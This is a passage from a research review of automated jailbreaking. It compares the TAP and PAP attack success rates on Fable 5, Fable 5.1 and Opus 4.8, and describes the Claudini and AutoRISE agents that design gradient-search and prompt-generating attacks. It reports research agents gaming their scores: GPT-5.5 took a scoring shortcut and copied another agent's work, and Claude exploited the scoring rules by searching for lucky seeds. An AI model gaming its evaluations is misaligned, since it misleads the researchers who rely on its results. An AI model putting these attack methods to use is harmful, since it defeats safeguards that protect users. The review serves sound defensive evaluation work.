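| Attempts, all attacks | 66,954 | 66,374 | 15,652 |
| Success with TAP (%) | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Success with PAP (%) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Success with TAP and PAP together (%) | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| The same, if all five judges must agree (%) | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Most of the attempts on the two older models used fixed disguises, which succeeded at most 0.17% of the time. Fable 5 was the most resistant to the two attacks tried on all three models, and the newer Fable 5.1 was the least. Fable 5 remains the most resistant at every judging threshold, but the other two models switch places if one or two judges' votes are enough to count an attack as successful.

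A serious weakness of the comparison with Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested that model some months later, with a newer attacker model. The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a better attacker alone could raise the success rate. Franco replies that the newer attacker should have affected both attacks about equally, and that the two Fable models show no gap under TAP once unanswered prompts are excluded, but Franco's own figures for answered prompts are 9.7% and 12.1%. A better attacker might also help PAP more than TAP, since PAP depends on a single rewrite while TAP can try again.

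Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were similar, at 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. But an empty reply is useless to an attacker, so the success rates over all attempts better show how many runs an attack needs. By that measure, TAP needed about 20 runs per confirmed answer on Fable 5 and 12 on Opus 4.8. Franco describes the attacks as cheap but abandoned the PAIR run against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

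### Harmful answers and universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among their fixed combinations. Anthropic reported the same result from more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing before launch, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. Neither result conflicts with 620 harmful answers. For example, if an attacker model writes a separate prompt for each of 1,000 requests and 50 prompts work, the attacker has 50 harmful answers but may have no prompt that works on more than one request.

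TAP would fall far short of the 75% that Timm and colleagues required, even if one instead treated TAP itself as the method because it runs the same way on every request. Franco divided the requests into 55 subcategories, and in misinformation, where Fable 5 was weakest, TAP and PAP together succeeded 21.7% of the time.

The two tests also cover different subjects. Timm and colleagues tested only weapons-related and cyber requests, while Franco included insults, financial advice and copyright. Both covered cybersecurity, where TAP and PAP got only four confirmed answers from Fable 5.

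*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, tried jailbreaks it already knew and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model during the test. A universal method would save a lot of effort for someone with many requests in a domain, but someone who wants one particular answer needs to succeed only once.

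It can also be unclear which safeguard an attack has beaten. HEAL Security reports that when Fable 5's separate classifiers flag a request in a high-risk area, the service passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Eduard Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that, after one widely publicised jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Franco did not model all the filters and monitoring of a commercial product, and these would probably lower the success rates. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make such counts easier to interpret.

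### Agents that design the attack

Automated attacks also differ in what they keep for later use. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) distinguishes methods that store strategies or memories from those that store whole algorithms or programs. *Claudini*, which appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, is of the second kind. Its agent designs new versions of gradient searches such as GCG and never writes a jailbreak prompt itself. In most runs, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's coding tool. It repeats four steps:

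1. It reads the code and results of the existing methods.
2. It proposes a new method and programs it.
3. It runs the method on a computing cluster, within a fixed computing budget.
4. It studies the result, and the new method joins the library for the next round.

The fixed budget prevents the agent from improving its score just by running an old method for longer. The library started with 33 published methods. For the main run, the researchers chose an artificial task, making a model output ten random tokens, because random text has no meaning for a method to exploit.

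They compared the agent with Optuna, a standard program for tuning a method's settings. Optuna ran 2,500 trials, 100 on each of 25 methods, while the agent ran 100 experiments. On new random targets, the best method Optuna tuned had a loss of 2.45, and the agent's best method had a loss of 0.26. Optuna could only adjust numbers within each method, whereas the agent could also change how a method worked.

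The agent relied heavily on the library. Its best loss on the training targets was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. These figures appear to be averages per token, since methods that made no progress scored about 12, roughly the loss from guessing at random among the model's 150,000 or so tokens. If so, the typical probability of each desired token was about 89% with the full library and 12% with only GCG and internet access.

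Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and then tuning the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search. The agent therefore depended on years of human research, but its combinations beat every method in the library.

The researchers also stepped in when needed. They moved the agent to a new model when progress slowed, and they corrected agents that found ways around the task. GPT-5.5, for example, found a shortcut that lowered the loss without improving the search, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 began to copy from a Claude agent on the same cluster, so the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point. Late in one run, Claude started to exploit the scoring rules, for instance by searching for lucky random seeds, which improved the training score but did not help on new targets.

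The agent's methods also beat existing ones against an open safety filter. In a prompt-injection test on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, the agent's best method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. The agent had developed that method on smaller, unrelated models.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) applies the same idea to targets that return only text. A coding agent, again Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts. After each five-minute test, the agent reads the results, keeps the edit if the score rose and undoes it if not. The score combines the success rate with measures of variety and coverage.

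Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to rewrite code helped by running the agent three times against GPT-4.1 with different permissions. The average success rate late in the run was 46% when the agent could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add prompt templates and 79% when it could change anything. The run with templates and the run with full freedom peaked at almost the same rate, 83% and 85%, so the advantage of full freedom was mainly greater consistency. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be chance. The judges also saw the attack prompt instead of the original request, which Hong and colleagues showed can greatly change the success rate.

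### Which costs the automation removes

Having a model conduct the conversation saves most of the human time per request, and a program can run many conversations at once. Someone still has to prepare the instructions, the judge and an attacker model that won't refuse the task. Rate limits and account bans also apply to automated queries as they do to a person's messages. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. That seems plausible for someone who already has good instructions, but their experiment did not test how well a novice could write those instructions.

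*Claudini* instead reduces the time that researchers spend inventing and tuning a search. The attack still takes a lot of computing. The budget in the main run was $10^{17}$ floating-point operations, about a quarter of what a full GCG run needs on an 8-billion-parameter model. If that limit applied separately to each of the five training targets, the 100 experiments used as much computing as 500 attacks, though this computing is spent only once, however often the resulting attack is used.

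The attacker also still needs white-box access. The algorithm transferred to a new model, but unlike in an ordinary transfer attack, the attacker had to run it on that model using its gradients.

AutoRISE needs neither gradients nor heavy computing. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15.4 hours to produce two sets of 200 prompts, or 29 cents per prompt, without a GPU of their own. On models not used in the search, one set succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing collection. The low price depends on having a capable coding agent and nine human-designed techniques as a starting point.

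### Agents as a minimum test, and whether to release them

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand an agent of this kind. Nasr and colleagues had shown how misleading tests with standard attacks can be, but designing an attack for each defence used to take an expert's time. If an agent can do much of that work, developers have less excuse for skipping it. *Claudini* also argues that anyone proposing a new attack should compare it with agent-tuned versions of older ones.

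This test is a sensible minimum, but passing it would be weak evidence of safety. An agent that mostly recombines known methods may miss a weakness that takes a new idea to find, and one that games its score can produce misleading results about a defence unless somebody checks its work. A white-box search also does not test how well a defence works against a persuasive conversation.

The same agents can help attackers. The *Claudini* team released their code and all the methods the agent found. They argue that the methods are not a large jump in strength, that they require white-box access, and that keeping them secret would mostly hinder defenders. The need for white-box access is reassuring for hosted models but much less so for open models, including open safety filters, because attackers can download their weights.

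Other groups have been more cautious. Hagendorff and colleagues left the attackers' instructions out of the journal article and offered them to researchers on request. Kurakin and colleagues observe that most developers of adaptive injection attacks keep their code or attacker models private for fear of misuse, so outsiders can't rerun those attacks on new models. The only reproducible open-source attacker Kurakin's group found had a very low success rate even against older models, which makes it a poor test of a new defence.

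Large developers can avoid this problem by building their own attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, and its researchers have internal models that don't refuse to attack. A small team with a new defence lacks that computing power and those models, so it benefits most from released tools.
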